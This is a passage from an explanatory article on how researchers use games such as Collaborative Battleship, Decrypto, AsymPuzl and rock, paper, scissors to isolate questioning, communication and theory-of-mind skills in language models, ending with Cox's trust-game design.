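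In real play, the error rate varies with the type of question. Human Spotters answered 92.8% of simple questions correctly but only 81.6% of vague ones, such as whether one ship is "close to" another. At those rates, a question with equally likely yes and no answers gives an average of 0.63 bits of information if it is simple and 0.31 if it is vague. The figure for vague questions is rough because there were only 49 of them.

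### How people played

Grand and colleagues recruited 42 people online and put them in pairs. Each pair played six games, swapping roles between games. Each person earned $8 plus a bonus that rose by 20 cents for each hit and fell by 10 cents for each miss. Captains used about 8 of their 15 questions per game. By the formula, with a 10% error rate, their questions averaged 0.35 bits out of a possible 0.53. Only 2.8% of the questions had answers that the Captain could already have worked out.

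Pairs who asked more questions had higher targeting scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weak evidence that the questions caused the higher scores, since more careful players may both ask more and shoot better. People averaged 0.615, while a simple program that asked no questions and always shot at the square most likely to hold a ship, given what it had uncovered, averaged 0.614. People's questions probably did help them and made up for less exact shooting, but this can't be seen from the score alone, so a researcher has to look at the questions and the shots separately.

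Some of the Spotters' wrong answers were helpful lies or misunderstandings rather than slips. One Captain asked whether the orange ship was vertical. It wasn't, but the Spotter said "yes", and on the next turn the Captain hit the green ship. Another Captain, after a run of misses, began a question with "you lied", although the Spotter had only understood an earlier question differently. A fixed error rate treats all three kinds of wrong answer as the same random event.

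### Replacing one part of a player

A Captain decides whether to ask or shoot, what to ask, and where to shoot. Grand and colleagues had language models play as Captain, then replaced some of the models' decisions with calculated ones. If the score jumps when one kind of decision is calculated, the model was making that kind of decision poorly.

The model proposes up to ten questions, and the calculation is used to select the one with the highest expected gain. It is also used to find the square most likely to hold a ship, given every shot and answer so far. To choose between asking and shooting, the Captain compares the best chance of a hit now with the best chance expected after one more question, multiplied by 0.95. If the best chance is 40% now and would rise to 50% on average after a question, the discounted figure is 47.5%, so the Captain asks. Without the discount, the Captain would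 ask whenever an answer could improve the next shot even slightly.

Each version played 54 games on the same 18 boards that people had used. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, acted as Spotter in all of them, so that differences between Captains wouldn't come from better or worse answers. The targeting scores were:

| Decisions made by the calculation | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
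| None | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| What to ask | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Where to shoot | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| What to ask and where to shoot | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| All three | 0.764 | 0.782 | not run |

When Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, chose its own questions, 18.5% were useless, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Letting the calculation choose Llama's questions cut the useless share to 0.2% and raised their average value from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, but hardly changed its targeting score. Letting the calculation choose the shots instead, while Llama still asked its own poor questions, nearly doubled the score.

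Grand and colleagues suggest that weaker models fail to turn information into accurate shots. The program that asks no questions points to a more basic problem, because it scores 0.614 with the same shooting rule as the calculation but no answers to use. Most of Llama's improvement, from 0.367 to 0.685, therefore requires no questions, only a sensible choice of square given what is already visible. Llama's own questions added the remaining 0.07 or so when a good shooter used the answers, and questions chosen by the calculation added about 0.13. Better questions helped more once the shooter could use the answers, so the measured importance of one decision depends on how well the others are made.

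Changing how one decision is made also affects the others. When the calculation replaced GPT-4o's own choice of shots, the share of useless questions fell from 14.6% to 6.2%, although GPT-4o still wrote all the questions. Better shots led to different positions, where GPT-4o asked better questions.

The study used the calculation to choose between asking and shooting only in models that already used it for the other two decisions, so the effect of this change alone is unknown. Adding it raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.03. Llama had tended to use up all its questions at the start of the game, and the calculation spread them out. Using the calculation to choose GPT-5's questions or shots made no significant difference, which suggests that GPT-5 was already choosing both about as well as the calculation.

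Grand and colleagues also matched players' games on the same board and counted the player who took fewer shots as the winner. Llama alone won 8% of these comparisons against people and none against GPT-5. With all three decisions handed over, it won 82% against people and 67% against GPT-5, at about a hundredth of GPT-5's cost. But this comparison doesn't count questions, and the assisted Llama asked nearly all of its 15 allowed questions in every game, while people and GPT-5 asked about eight. Part of its advantage came from these extra questions. If each question counted as a shot, the margin would probably shrink.

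The same method worked on *Guess Who?*, in which a player identifies a character from a set by asking about features such as hats and beards. This version had 100 characters, and the player had to ask exactly eight questions and then make one guess, so the only decisions to hand over were which questions to ask and which character to guess. Llama's success rate rose from 30% to 45% with better questions, 55% with better guessing and 72% with both. GPT-4o's rose from 62% to 73%, 67% and 90% respectively.

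Better questions helped far more here than in Battleship. This makes sense because a *Guess Who?* player learns only from the answers, whereas a Battleship player also learns from every shot. For GPT-4o, questions even look like the larger weakness, though with 60 games per version, the gap between 73% and 67% could easily be chance. A weakness found this way is specific to the model and the game. In related work on training, *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes language models that learned to imitate this kind of calculation, but the skill did not carry over to a task left out of the training.

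### Why the most informative question may not be the most useful

The calculation picks questions by information gain, but a Captain wants hits. Suppose only one ship square remains to be found. It is A or B with probability 1/4 each, or C, D or E with probability 1/6 each. The Captain can ask one question before shooting, and the Spotter always answers correctly.

| Question | Information gain | Chance of a hit with one shot | Average shots needed if shots are unlimited |
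|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25% | 2.75 |
| Is it on A or B? | 1 bit | 42% | 1.75 |
| Is it on A or C? | 0.98 bits | 50% | 1.67 |
| Is it on A? | 0.81 bits | 50% | 2.00 |

Asking about A and B together is the most informative question, because it alone splits the probability exactly in half. But a "yes" leaves the Captain to choose between the two best targets, A and B, and a "no" rules out both and leaves three other squares. Asking about A and C gains slightly less information, but it separates A from B, so either answer leaves one of the two best targets to shoot at.

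Asking about A alone is just as good if the Captain has one shot left, but it is the worst of the three if the Captain has many. A question's usefulness depends on what the player can do afterwards, which a measure in bits leaves out.

Decision theory has a measure that includes it, called the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models that must decide whether to ask a user for clarification. The value of a question is

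value = (expected payoff of the best action after the answer) − (expected payoff of the best action now)

and the model should ask only if this exceeds the cost of asking. If a hit is worth one point and the Captain has one shot, asking about A and C is worth 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points, and asking about A and B is worth 0.17. At a price of 0.2 points, only the less informative question is worth asking.

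The measure also depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions with animals, where a correct answer was worth 1, and with medical diagnoses, where it was worth 10. Multiplying the reward by ten multiplies the value of every question by ten but doesn't change its information gain. Across these and two other tasks, using this value to decide whether to ask matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

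Early experiments with Battleship used payoffs in this way. Gureckis and Markant (2009), in *Active learning strategies in a spatial concept learning game*, charged people for each look, penalised errors in a later test, and valued a look by the points it was expected to gain. People were generally effective by that standard. In most positions, the same look serves both accuracy and payoff. Meder and Nelson (2012), in *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, used a computer to search for situations in which the look that most improves accuracy differs from the one that most improves payoff. Designers can use these situations to tell which of the two goals a player is pursuing.

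A player who looks only one step ahead can also undervalue information. In the two-test game that Soloviev and Halpern analyse, with its penalty of 16 for a wrong guess, one test can never make a player sure enough to guess. Even after a "true" result, the probability that at least one statement is true is 87.5%, below the 94.1% required. The first test therefore has no value by itself, and a player looking one step ahead would decline it, although two tests together are worth about 0.05 points. Dong and colleagues and Grand and colleagues both use one-step rules, which would stop too early in a game like this.

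### Games made only of questions

Some designers remove the shooting and keep only the questions. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) gave language models up to 30 yes/no questions to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities. A second model answered each question, and a third crossed off the cities that the answer ruled out. The gain from a question is the drop in log₂ of the number of cities left, which starts at log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits.

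This is the gain a question actually produced, which can differ from its expected gain. "Is it Tokyo?" is a poor first question that gains 0.17 bits on average, but it gains the full 5.32 bits if the city is Tokyo. Averaging over many games evens out the luck. A larger limitation is that any game that narrows the list to one city gains 5.32 bits in total, whatever the questions were. The average gain per question is then 5.32 divided by the number of questions, so it adds little information beyond the length of the game.

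The measure is more informative when a model loses. When Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to play without seeing the list of remaining cities, it won 94% of games if it reasoned step by step before asking and 8% if it did not. Yet without reasoning, its questions still gained 4.95 bits on average, typically enough to leave only one or two cities, and it failed to name the right one. The instructions may partly explain this, because they told the model to avoid questions that reveal the target, even though it could win only by naming the target. A model can therefore gather nearly all the information and still lose because it followed its instructions, as well as because it could not draw a conclusion.

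In the city game, information is useful only for giving a final answer, and asking a question takes nothing but time. Like Collaborative Battleship and *Guess Who?*, the game needs a complete list of possibilities. Yuanqi Du, who works on AI for chemistry, says in Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better* (2026) that understanding the whole space of hypotheses is "the hardest part" of choosing which to pursue.

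*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) removed the list. A model had to identify an everyday object within 50 questions of any form, such as "What material is it made of?" Llama-3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, succeeded in 39% of 858 games. It often asked strings of near-identical questions, such as whether the object came from Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Forbidding two questions of the same type in a row raised its success rate to 80%, and requiring open-ended questions raised it to 97%, so the low score had come largely from habits that an instruction could change.

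Without a list, there is no exact belief to measure. Hutson and colleagues had another language model read each answer and score the concepts it supported, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". They used the scores to update probabilities over concepts, and measured the gain from a question by how far those probabilities moved. Games with a higher average gain tended to be shorter, with correlations of −0.63 for Llama and −0.90 or stronger for four human players, two of whom were among the researchers.

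These correlations probably overstate how well the measure captures good questions. A concept that no earlier answer has suggested starts with a probability of one in a trillion. If an answer raises that to 10%, the question scores about 3.7 bits for that concept alone, while a question that settles an evenly balanced yes/no scores 1 bit. Scores are therefore higher when answers bring up new concepts, which happens most in the early turns. Short games consist mainly of early turns, so they would tend to have a high average even if the questions were no better.

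In Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s, players experiment instead of asking questions. One player invents a secret rule about which cards may follow which, such as that colours must alternate, and the others compete to discover it by playing cards and seeing whether they are accepted. Louapre (2026) adapted the game for a single player in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*. The player has no rivals to race or hide ideas from, though the scoring still rewards finding the rule quickly. Each turn, the model plays a card, states its best guess at the rule and its confidence in that guess, and decides whether to submit it. For a correct submission, the model scores 31 points minus the number of turns taken. It loses 2 points for each wrong submission.

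Because the model states a rule every turn, Louapre could rescore each game as if the model had submitted the first correct rule it stated, with no penalty for earlier mistakes. The difference between the two scores measures how much the model lost by submitting too early or too late. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest ordinary score, 17.0, and would have scored 20.5 under the second method. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 eventually solved 95% of the games but held the correct rule for an average of 3.5 turns before submitting it.

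Submitting a rule now instead of a turn later saves one point if the rule is right and loses two if it is wrong, so Louapre puts the threshold at a confidence of two thirds. The true threshold is slightly lower, because the player also learns from a rejected submission that the rule is wrong. The models needed more caution than the threshold implies, because when they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time.

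Louapre's two scores separate finding the rule from deciding when to submit it, but they do not separate playing informative cards from reasoning well about the results. A model could find rules quickly by being good at either. Researchers could find out which skill is responsible by having a calculation choose the cards while the model states the rules, as Grand and colleagues did with questions and shots.

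## Testing communication and reasoning about others with other difficulties removed

In Collaborative Battleship, the Spotter only answers questions, so the Captain alone decides what to talk about. In most conversations, however, each party knows something the other needs and has to judge what the other already knows. To study this kind of exchange, designers divide the information so that no player can succeed alone. They also remove demands such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and long memory, so that failures are less likely to have causes unrelated to communication.

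### A puzzle that neither player can solve alone

*AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) gives two language-model players, Alice and Bob, different views of a row of coloured shapes. Suppose the solution is a red circle, a blue square and a green triangle, in that order. Alice sees the shapes in order but without their colours, while Bob sees each shape's colour but not its position. If Alice knows which three colours are in use, she has six ways to assign them, and Bob has six ways to order his pieces. Each player therefore lacks log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of information that the other can supply.

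On each turn, Alice sends a message and changes her working answer, and then Bob reads the message and does the same. They win when both working answers match the solution. If Alice's first message is "circle, square, triangle", Bob can order his pieces and reply with the three colours, which Alice fills in on the second turn. Two turns are enough for a puzzle of any size if both players send everything they know. Pairs had ten turns to solve a five-piece puzzle.

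On every turn, the computer repeats the instructions, the player's working answer and original clues, and the latest messages to rule out forgetting. Cadet and colleagues accept that this makes the players unlike agents that rely on their own memory.

They also checked that a single model could solve the puzzle when it had all the information. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, solved every five-piece puzzle alone but none as a pair, whatever feedback the pair received. Llama 3.2-11B, a small Meta model, solved 80% alone and none as a pair. Both models could evidently match shapes to colours and write the answer in the required format. In one Llama game, the two players kept repeating their own messages without responding to each other.

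The divided puzzle also requires players to understand what their partner can see. With an early version of the instructions, some players shared nothing. Cadet and colleagues suspected that these players thought their partner could see their changes to the puzzle, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to say that only the message would reach the partner. The score doesn't show whether a player who makes this mistake misread the rules or failed to consider the partner's position.

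### When more feedback hurts

Cadet and colleagues also varied what the players learned about their progress. The table shows the percentage of 30 five-piece puzzles solved by three models of moderate ability, including gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

| What the computer tells both players | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 43% | 53% |
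| Whether their own answer is right | 73% | 47% | 93% |
| Which of their own positions are wrong | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Whether the whole puzzle is solved | 73% | 40% | 90% |
| Whether each player's answer is right | 83% | 80% | 90% |
| Which positions are wrong in both answers | 37% | 57% | 97% |

Detailed feedback on a player's own mistakes helped all three models, but adding details of the partner's mistakes cut Claude 3.5's success rate from 83% to 37%. This is probably because players can't see their partner's working answer. If Alice learns that Bob's second and fourth positions are wrong, she has nothing definite to correct. Showing each player the partner's answer would test this explanation.

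In a revised version from April 2026, Cadet and colleagues allowed 15 turns instead of ten, and the extra detail hurt again. Claude 3.5 fell from 100% to 77%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 73% to 43%. Other results changed a lot between versions. When GPT-4o players knew only whether each answer was right, they solved 80% of puzzles in the first version but 40% in the second, despite having more turns. The evidence that extra detail hurts is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it hurts.

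### When sending everything is free

In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.0 solved every puzzle, usually in two turns, by sending everything they knew at once. GPT-5 did the same in the revised version, where it finished 29 of 30 twenty-piece puzzles in two turns.

When players share a goal and can exchange unlimited private messages without penalty, a player can do no better than to send its partner everything it sees. The game can still test whether a player discovers this and whether the partner uses what it receives. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B usually sent their full views in small puzzles but asked about a few pieces at a time in larger ones, and Llama's success fell from 100% with five pieces to zero with twenty. But the game can't test whether a player knows which facts are worth sending, because they all are when there is no penalty for sending them.

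A limit on messages would bring back the choice of what to say. Suppose each message could carry only one fact. In the three-piece puzzle, once Alice knows that the circle is red and the square is blue, she can work out that the triangle is green. If Bob then sent her a message about the triangle, he would have overlooked what she could infer. Cadet and colleagues suggest restricting the channel in future work, but so far they have instead made the puzzle harder by adding shapes that don't belong to the solution.

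Three extra shapes in Alice's clues cut Claude 3.5's success rate from 100% to 23%, while three in Bob's clues made no difference. Cadet and colleagues explain that Alice has to keep track of positions, which the extra shapes disrupt, while Bob only has to match shapes with colours. The extra shapes therefore brought back a difficulty with keeping count, which has little to do with communication. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 still solved every puzzle, usually by trying to find out early which pieces didn't belong.

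### Adding an eavesdropper

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts the board game Decrypto to test communication and theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes or intends. An opponent hears every message, which gives players a reason to withhold some information.

Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder and 4 plane. Their opponent, Eve, doesn't know them. On each turn Alice draws a secret code of three different digits, say 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and Eve then guess the code separately. Bob can connect "bass" with jazz, but on the first turn Eve has nothing to connect it with, so she has a 1 in 24 chance of guessing the code.

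After the guesses, everyone sees the code. Eve now knows that "Zeus" referred to digit 3, and if a later hint for the same digit is "lightning", she may conclude that the keyword is related to storms. Alice and Bob lose after two wrong guesses by Bob or two correct guesses by Eve, and win if they survive eight turns. Alice's hints must be clear enough for Bob to understand, but they get riskier as Eve sees more of them.

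Lupu and colleagues show that Bob should also take Eve into account, although he isn't trying to mislead her. In their model, Bob's belief in a code is proportional to

*L*^(λβ) × (1 − *E*)^(λε)

Here *L* is the probability of the code given only the meaning of the hints, and *E* is the probability that Eve would guess that code. β represents how much a wrong guess by Bob would matter on this turn, and ε how much a correct guess by Eve would matter, both on a scale from 0 to 1. λ is how reliably Alice picks good hints. The formula treats Alice as having equally good hints available for every code.

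Suppose the hints fit two codes equally well, and Eve would guess code A with probability 0.6 and code B with probability 0.1. With λ, β and ε all equal to 1, the weights are 0.4 and 0.9, so Bob should assign B a probability of 69%. He uses his belief about what Alice thinks Eve believes to infer that Alice would have avoided these hints if the code had been A, because Eve would probably have guessed it.

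If Eve hasn't guessed a code correctly before the eighth turn, a correct guess on that turn can't win her the game. ε is then zero, so Bob should go by the meaning of the hints alone. Comparing this turn with the one before could show whether players adjust to Eve, although the comparison would also have to account for her longer list of hints.

### What the designers left out

Lupu and colleagues wanted a game that was easy in every respect except reasoning about other players. Their game doesn't require mathematics, tool use, spatial reasoning or the symbolic reasoning needed in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players don't have to track moving objects, as they do in many story-based tests of theory of mind. They also avoided written descriptions of physical scenes, which can bias a model's answers for unrelated reasons. Games are short, and players can always consult the list of past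 hints. The hints depend on meaning, so how a model divides text into tokens (the chunks it processes) matters little.

The wording of instructions could also cause failure. Lupu and colleagues tried 625 combinations of prompts on two Llama models and found that game length depended mainly on the model.

The game still requires knowledge of words and culture. In a puzzle for their readers, Lupu and colleagues use the same four keywords with the hints "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". The answer is 4-1-3, because a plane has two dimensions, programmers can "clone" or "star" a project on the website GitHub, and the band AC/DC recorded "Thunderstruck". A reader who fails may not know the song. Choosing a hint that suits the partner's knowledge is part of the skill under test, so removing this demand would also remove some of the mechanism.

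### Playing well by word association

Lupu and colleagues compared the language models with much simpler programs based on word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The Alice program picks a hint at random from the *K* words closest to a keyword, leaving out any that are closer to another keyword. The Bob program assigns each hint to the closest keyword, so it is never wrong if both programs use the same embedding.

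Raising *K* makes the hints more obscure for Eve but no harder for a Bob that uses the same embedding as Alice, so the pair can become very strong without reasoning about anyone. The two programs are better described as sharing a codebook than as having perfect theory of mind, the description Lupu and colleagues use. When Alice and Bob used different embeddings, GloVe and Word2Vec, and *K* was above 128, most games ended because Bob misunderstood. For example, "oil" is among the 50 words closest to "fire" in GloVe but not among the closest thousand in Word2Vec.

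With *K* set to 16, where the two embeddings still agree reasonably well, the programs played better with each other than any of the language models tested did, but they did poorly with language models as partners. The conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* on the ICML website claims only that language models lag behind these programs on "key game metrics".

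For a human comparison, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. The humans won 40% of the games. The researchers then replayed the games with the same human hints but replaced the player acting as either Bob or Eve.

| Replacement | Human–model team's wins when it replaces Bob | Human team's wins when it replaces Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, with extended reasoning | 17% | 20% |
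| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 3% | 47% |
| GloVe program | 0% | 20% |
| Word2Vec program | 0% | 40% |

Every replacement for Bob did worse than the human. Reusing the recorded hints makes the comparison fair to each model, but it may make the models look worse than they would in live play, where a human Alice who saw her partner misunderstand would probably choose plainer hints.

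The human team won as few games against GloVe as against the best language models, although GloVe guessed fewer codes. Ten games are too few to rank these players, but the result suggests that a player can play Eve fairly well by noticing which words go together. Success as Eve is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind.

Researchers still use the game to compare training methods. *ToM2Vec* (2026), which adds special tokens to a language model to help it coordinate with others, reports win rates separately for Bob's and Eve's roles. Its method did significantly better than the alternatives in seven of ten comparisons.

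### Tests of belief inside the game

Winning at Decrypto takes several skills, so Lupu and colleagues also asked players questions during the game. One set adapts an experiment in which a child opens a Smarties box, finds pencils, and has to say what they thought was inside before opening it, or what another child would think was inside.

On each turn after the first, a model playing Eve gets three separate prompts. Prompt A asks it to guess the keywords. Prompt B reveals the keywords and asks what it thought they were before, and prompt C reveals them and asks what a second interceptor would have thought. Only turns with a wrong answer to A count. To pass the weak version of the test, the model must answer B or C with something other than the true keywords. To pass the strong version, it must repeat its answer to A exactly.

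Most models did well on the weak version, and none scored above 10% on the strong one. The strong version may be too strict to show that they failed to understand false beliefs. The model can't see its earlier answer, so it has to produce the same four words again. If it had an even chance of repeating each word, independently of the others, it would repeat all four only about 6% of the time. For prompt C, a second interceptor also has no reason to make the same wrong guess. The weak version is too lenient, because a model can pass by naming any four wrong words.

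In the other test, Alice gives her hints and then predicts Eve's guess. Eve guessed the code correctly about 52% of the time. Every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that she would guess it correctly on nearly every turn, even the first, when she could only guess at random. Telling the models in capitals that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference.

Llama was nevertheless the worst at predicting Eve's exact guess, perhaps partly because a model that correctly expects Eve to fail must still predict which wrong code she will choose. A model can be right about half the time by always predicting the true code, since Eve guesses it about that often. How often a model expects Eve to succeed is a more telling measure.

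Lupu and colleagues were surprised that Llama 3.1-70B did better on these tests than newer reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

### One inference inside a larger game

Another approach is to keep a complex game but study a role that depends mainly on one skill. In the social deduction game Avalon, a good team tries to complete missions that a hidden evil team tries to spoil. One good player, called Merlin, secretly knows who is evil. If the missions succeed, the evil team can still win by having its Assassin correctly name Merlin.

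*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes training a language model on wins and losses in one fixed role at a time. The model improved most clearly and steadily as the Assassin. Results for Merlin and for ordinary good and evil players were much noisier. The researchers' explanation is that much of the Assassin's reward depends on working out who Merlin is, while the reward in other roles depends on a mixture of voting, persuasion, concealment and teamwork.

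This explanation fits the training results, but the Assassin also takes part in the missions, so some of the improvement could come from better mission play. Counting how often the Assassin named Merlin correctly would separate that from better identification of Merlin. Even then, the model might have learned to recognize a habit of the particular program playing Merlin. Testing it against a new opponent would show whether it had.

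Recordings of people playing a game can provide evidence about their reasoning that the game's result doesn't. *InMind* (2025) uses 30 complete human games of Avalon, with notes on the player's strategy made during play and reflections written afterwards. Researchers can compare a model's account of a player's reasoning with the player's own.

### Predicting others and acting on the prediction

When Alice predicts that Eve will guess the code, she contradicts her choice of hints, because she should have chosen others if she expected this while choosing. A model's answer to a question about another player may therefore have little to do with how it plays. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) had already pointed to a similar gap in stories, between inferring what a character knows and using that to predict or judge the character's behaviour.

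Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that most tests of theory of mind measure only prediction, which they call literal theory of mind. They want tests of functional theory of mind, which is how well a player adapts to a particular partner. It is usually safe to assume that a person who can predict someone else will use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption isn't safe for language models.

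To measure the two separately, they used matrix games, in which both players choose a move at the same time and a table gives the payoffs. In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The measure of adaptation is regret:

regret = sum over rounds of (payoff of the best policy − payoff received)

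Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best policy is to play paper every time, which scores 1 per round. Random play averages 0, so its regret is 1 per round. Riemer and colleagues also asked each model to predict the opponent's move, and calculated the regret of a player that always made the best reply to those predictions. Each wrong prediction adds 1 or 2 points to that player's regret.

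| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret per round from following its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played about as badly as a random player. The DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before answering, played nearly perfectly but made poor predictions. A test of prediction alone would have ranked Llama-2 higher, even though it played much worse.

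Playing each move a third of the time is the equilibrium policy in this game, and no opponent can exploit it, so someone could defend Llama-2's play as cautious. Riemer and colleagues reply that equilibrium play guards against a worst-case opponent, while language models mostly deal with people and programs that are far from perfect. Against an opponent that has played rock fifty times, equilibrium play averages one point less per round than playing paper.

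Giving the model the prediction provides stronger evidence that using a prediction is a separate difficulty from making one. When Llama-3 70B was told the opponent's actual next move, its regret was still 0.24 per round, or 0.15 if the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. The simple learning program had a lower regret of 0.08, although it had to learn the opponent's habit. Grand and colleagues used the same method in Battleship.

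The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask for the prediction. Mixtral's 96.7% came from a prompt that had it continue the record of play. Its accuracy fell to 59.6% when it answered a direct question, and to 33.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when it reasoned step by step before answering. Continuing a long run of "rock" doesn't require any idea of another player, so the high figure may not have measured theory of mind.

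Low regret doesn't require theory of mind in the ordinary sense. A simple learning program can achieve it by keeping a table of which moves have worked, without representing anyone's beliefs. An opponent that always plays rock also has no beliefs that affect its play. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what it achieves. Their games measure adaptation cleanly, but Decrypto comes closer to testing whether players reason about what others know.

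Adapting to a fixed habit also doesn't guarantee success against a partner who responds. The DeepSeek model's regret in rock, paper, scissors rose from 0.07 to 0.91 when its opponents' moves depended on earlier ones. But in the battle of the sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the model did better with responsive partners than with fixed ones.

Some newer tests measure beliefs and actions in the same game. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes MafiaScope, in which, after every public statement, players of the social deduction game Mafia report who they think has which role. MafiaScope collects these reports on a copy of the game record, so they can't affect play, and compares them with the players' votes. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) introduces a game in which players must influence a partner's beliefs through words and nonverbal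 signals. Reversing one player's score makes the game competitive instead of cooperative.

A player that does act on its predictions may still do better to ignore them. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, calculate how accurate a belief about a teammate must be before acting on it helps. If acting on a correct belief gains 1 point and acting on a wrong one loses *c*, the break-even accuracy is

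*c* / (1 + *c*)

Acting breaks even at 50% accuracy when gains and losses are equal, and at 75% when a mistake loses three times what a success gains. A player with 70% accuracy should therefore act in the first case and hold back in the second.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether several players make the same mistakes. Suppose two players each misread a teammate 20% of the time, and the team suffers only when both are wrong. That happens 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always err together. In tests of models from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 5.5, the error rate on teammates the models had evidence about fell from 32% to 11%. The chance that three copies of a model all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%, whereas it would have fallen to 0.15% if their errors were independent.

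## Comparing two versions of a game that differ in one feature

However much a designer simplifies a game, it still requires skills other than the one being studied. Decrypto players need to know words, and InfoChess players have to hide as well as seek. Instead of simplifying one game further, a researcher can run two versions that differ in one feature and attribute the difference in behaviour to that feature. Neither version has to isolate the mechanism by itself, because whatever else the players do affects both and cancels out.

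### The logic of subtraction

Let *m* be the amount of some behaviour that the mechanism produces, and *b* the amount that everything else produces. Then

behaviour with the feature = *m* + *b*

behaviour without the feature = *b*

difference = *m*

The researcher doesn't have to know how large *b* is or what it consists of. But *b* has to be the same in both versions, which means that the removed feature must not interact with what remains. If removing the feature changes *b* to *b*′, the difference becomes

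*m* + (*b* − *b*′)

and the two averages alone can't show how much of it belongs to each part.

Suppose a researcher lets one group of Battleship Captains ask questions and forbids another group from asking. The gap in their scores measures the value of asking only if both groups are equally good at shooting with what they know. Captains who can't ask may think harder about each shot and so shoot better, in which case the gap understates the value of asking.

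Measuring the difference between two versions also takes more data than measuring the average for one. Chance affects both averages, so if different people play each version, the difference takes about four times as many players in total to measure with the same precision. Having the same people play both versions can reduce this number, since their personal habits then cancel out too, but they may learn something from the first version that changes how they play the second.

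### Separating trust from generosity

Economists have used this method to study motives they can't control directly. With induced value, an experimenter can set what a fictitious good is worth to a buyer, but not how much the buyer cares about what others earn. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) studies a game in which this concern makes the results hard to interpret.

In the investment game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995, two strangers each start with $10. The first mover can send any whole number of dollars to the second mover, and the experimenter triples that amount. The second mover can then return any part of the tripled money. If both players care only about their own earnings, the second mover returns nothing, and the first mover expects this and sends nothing. They finish with $20 between them, but would have had $40 if the first mover had sent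 all $10.

Most first movers send money, which many economists had taken as evidence of trust. They had also taken the money returned as evidence of reciprocity, a wish to repay kindness. But a generous person might send money without expecting any back, since giving the partner a dollar costs only 33 cents. A second mover who dislikes inequality might return money without feeling indebted. If the first mover sends $5, the first mover has $5 left and the second mover has $25, so returning $10 leaves them with $15 each.

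Cox therefore added two versions of the game. In one, the second mover can't return anything, so a first mover who sends money can't be hoping to get some back. In the other, the first mover makes no decision. The players start with the unequal amounts that pairs in the investment game had after money was sent, and the second mover decides whether to give some away. The second mover may still give out of generosity but has no kindness to repay.

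| Version | Pairs | Average sent | Average returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment game | 32 | $5.97 | $4.94 |
| Second mover can't return money | 30 | $3.63 | – |
| First mover makes no decision | 32 | – | $2.06 |

The difference in the amounts sent, $2.34, measures trust and accounts for 39% of the money sent. The difference in the amounts returned, $2.88, measures reciprocity and accounts for 58% of the money returned. In the investment game, 26 of 32 first movers sent something, and 19 of 30 did so when nothing could come back. A researcher who had run only the investment game might have wrongly called all 26 trusting.

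Cox copied the starting amounts in the third version from actual pairs, because second movers with more money might return more for that reason alone. Cox didn't tell the players where the amounts came from, in case they felt they owed something to whoever had made the original choice. In all three versions, players collected their money from lettered mailboxes with private keys, so even the experimenters didn't know who had been generous.

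Cox defines trust as sending more than you would if the recipient could send nothing back, which is a comparison between two choices by the same person. Each person in the experiment played only one version, so the experiment measures how much trust there was on average but can't identify who trusted.

### Whether the other motives stay the same

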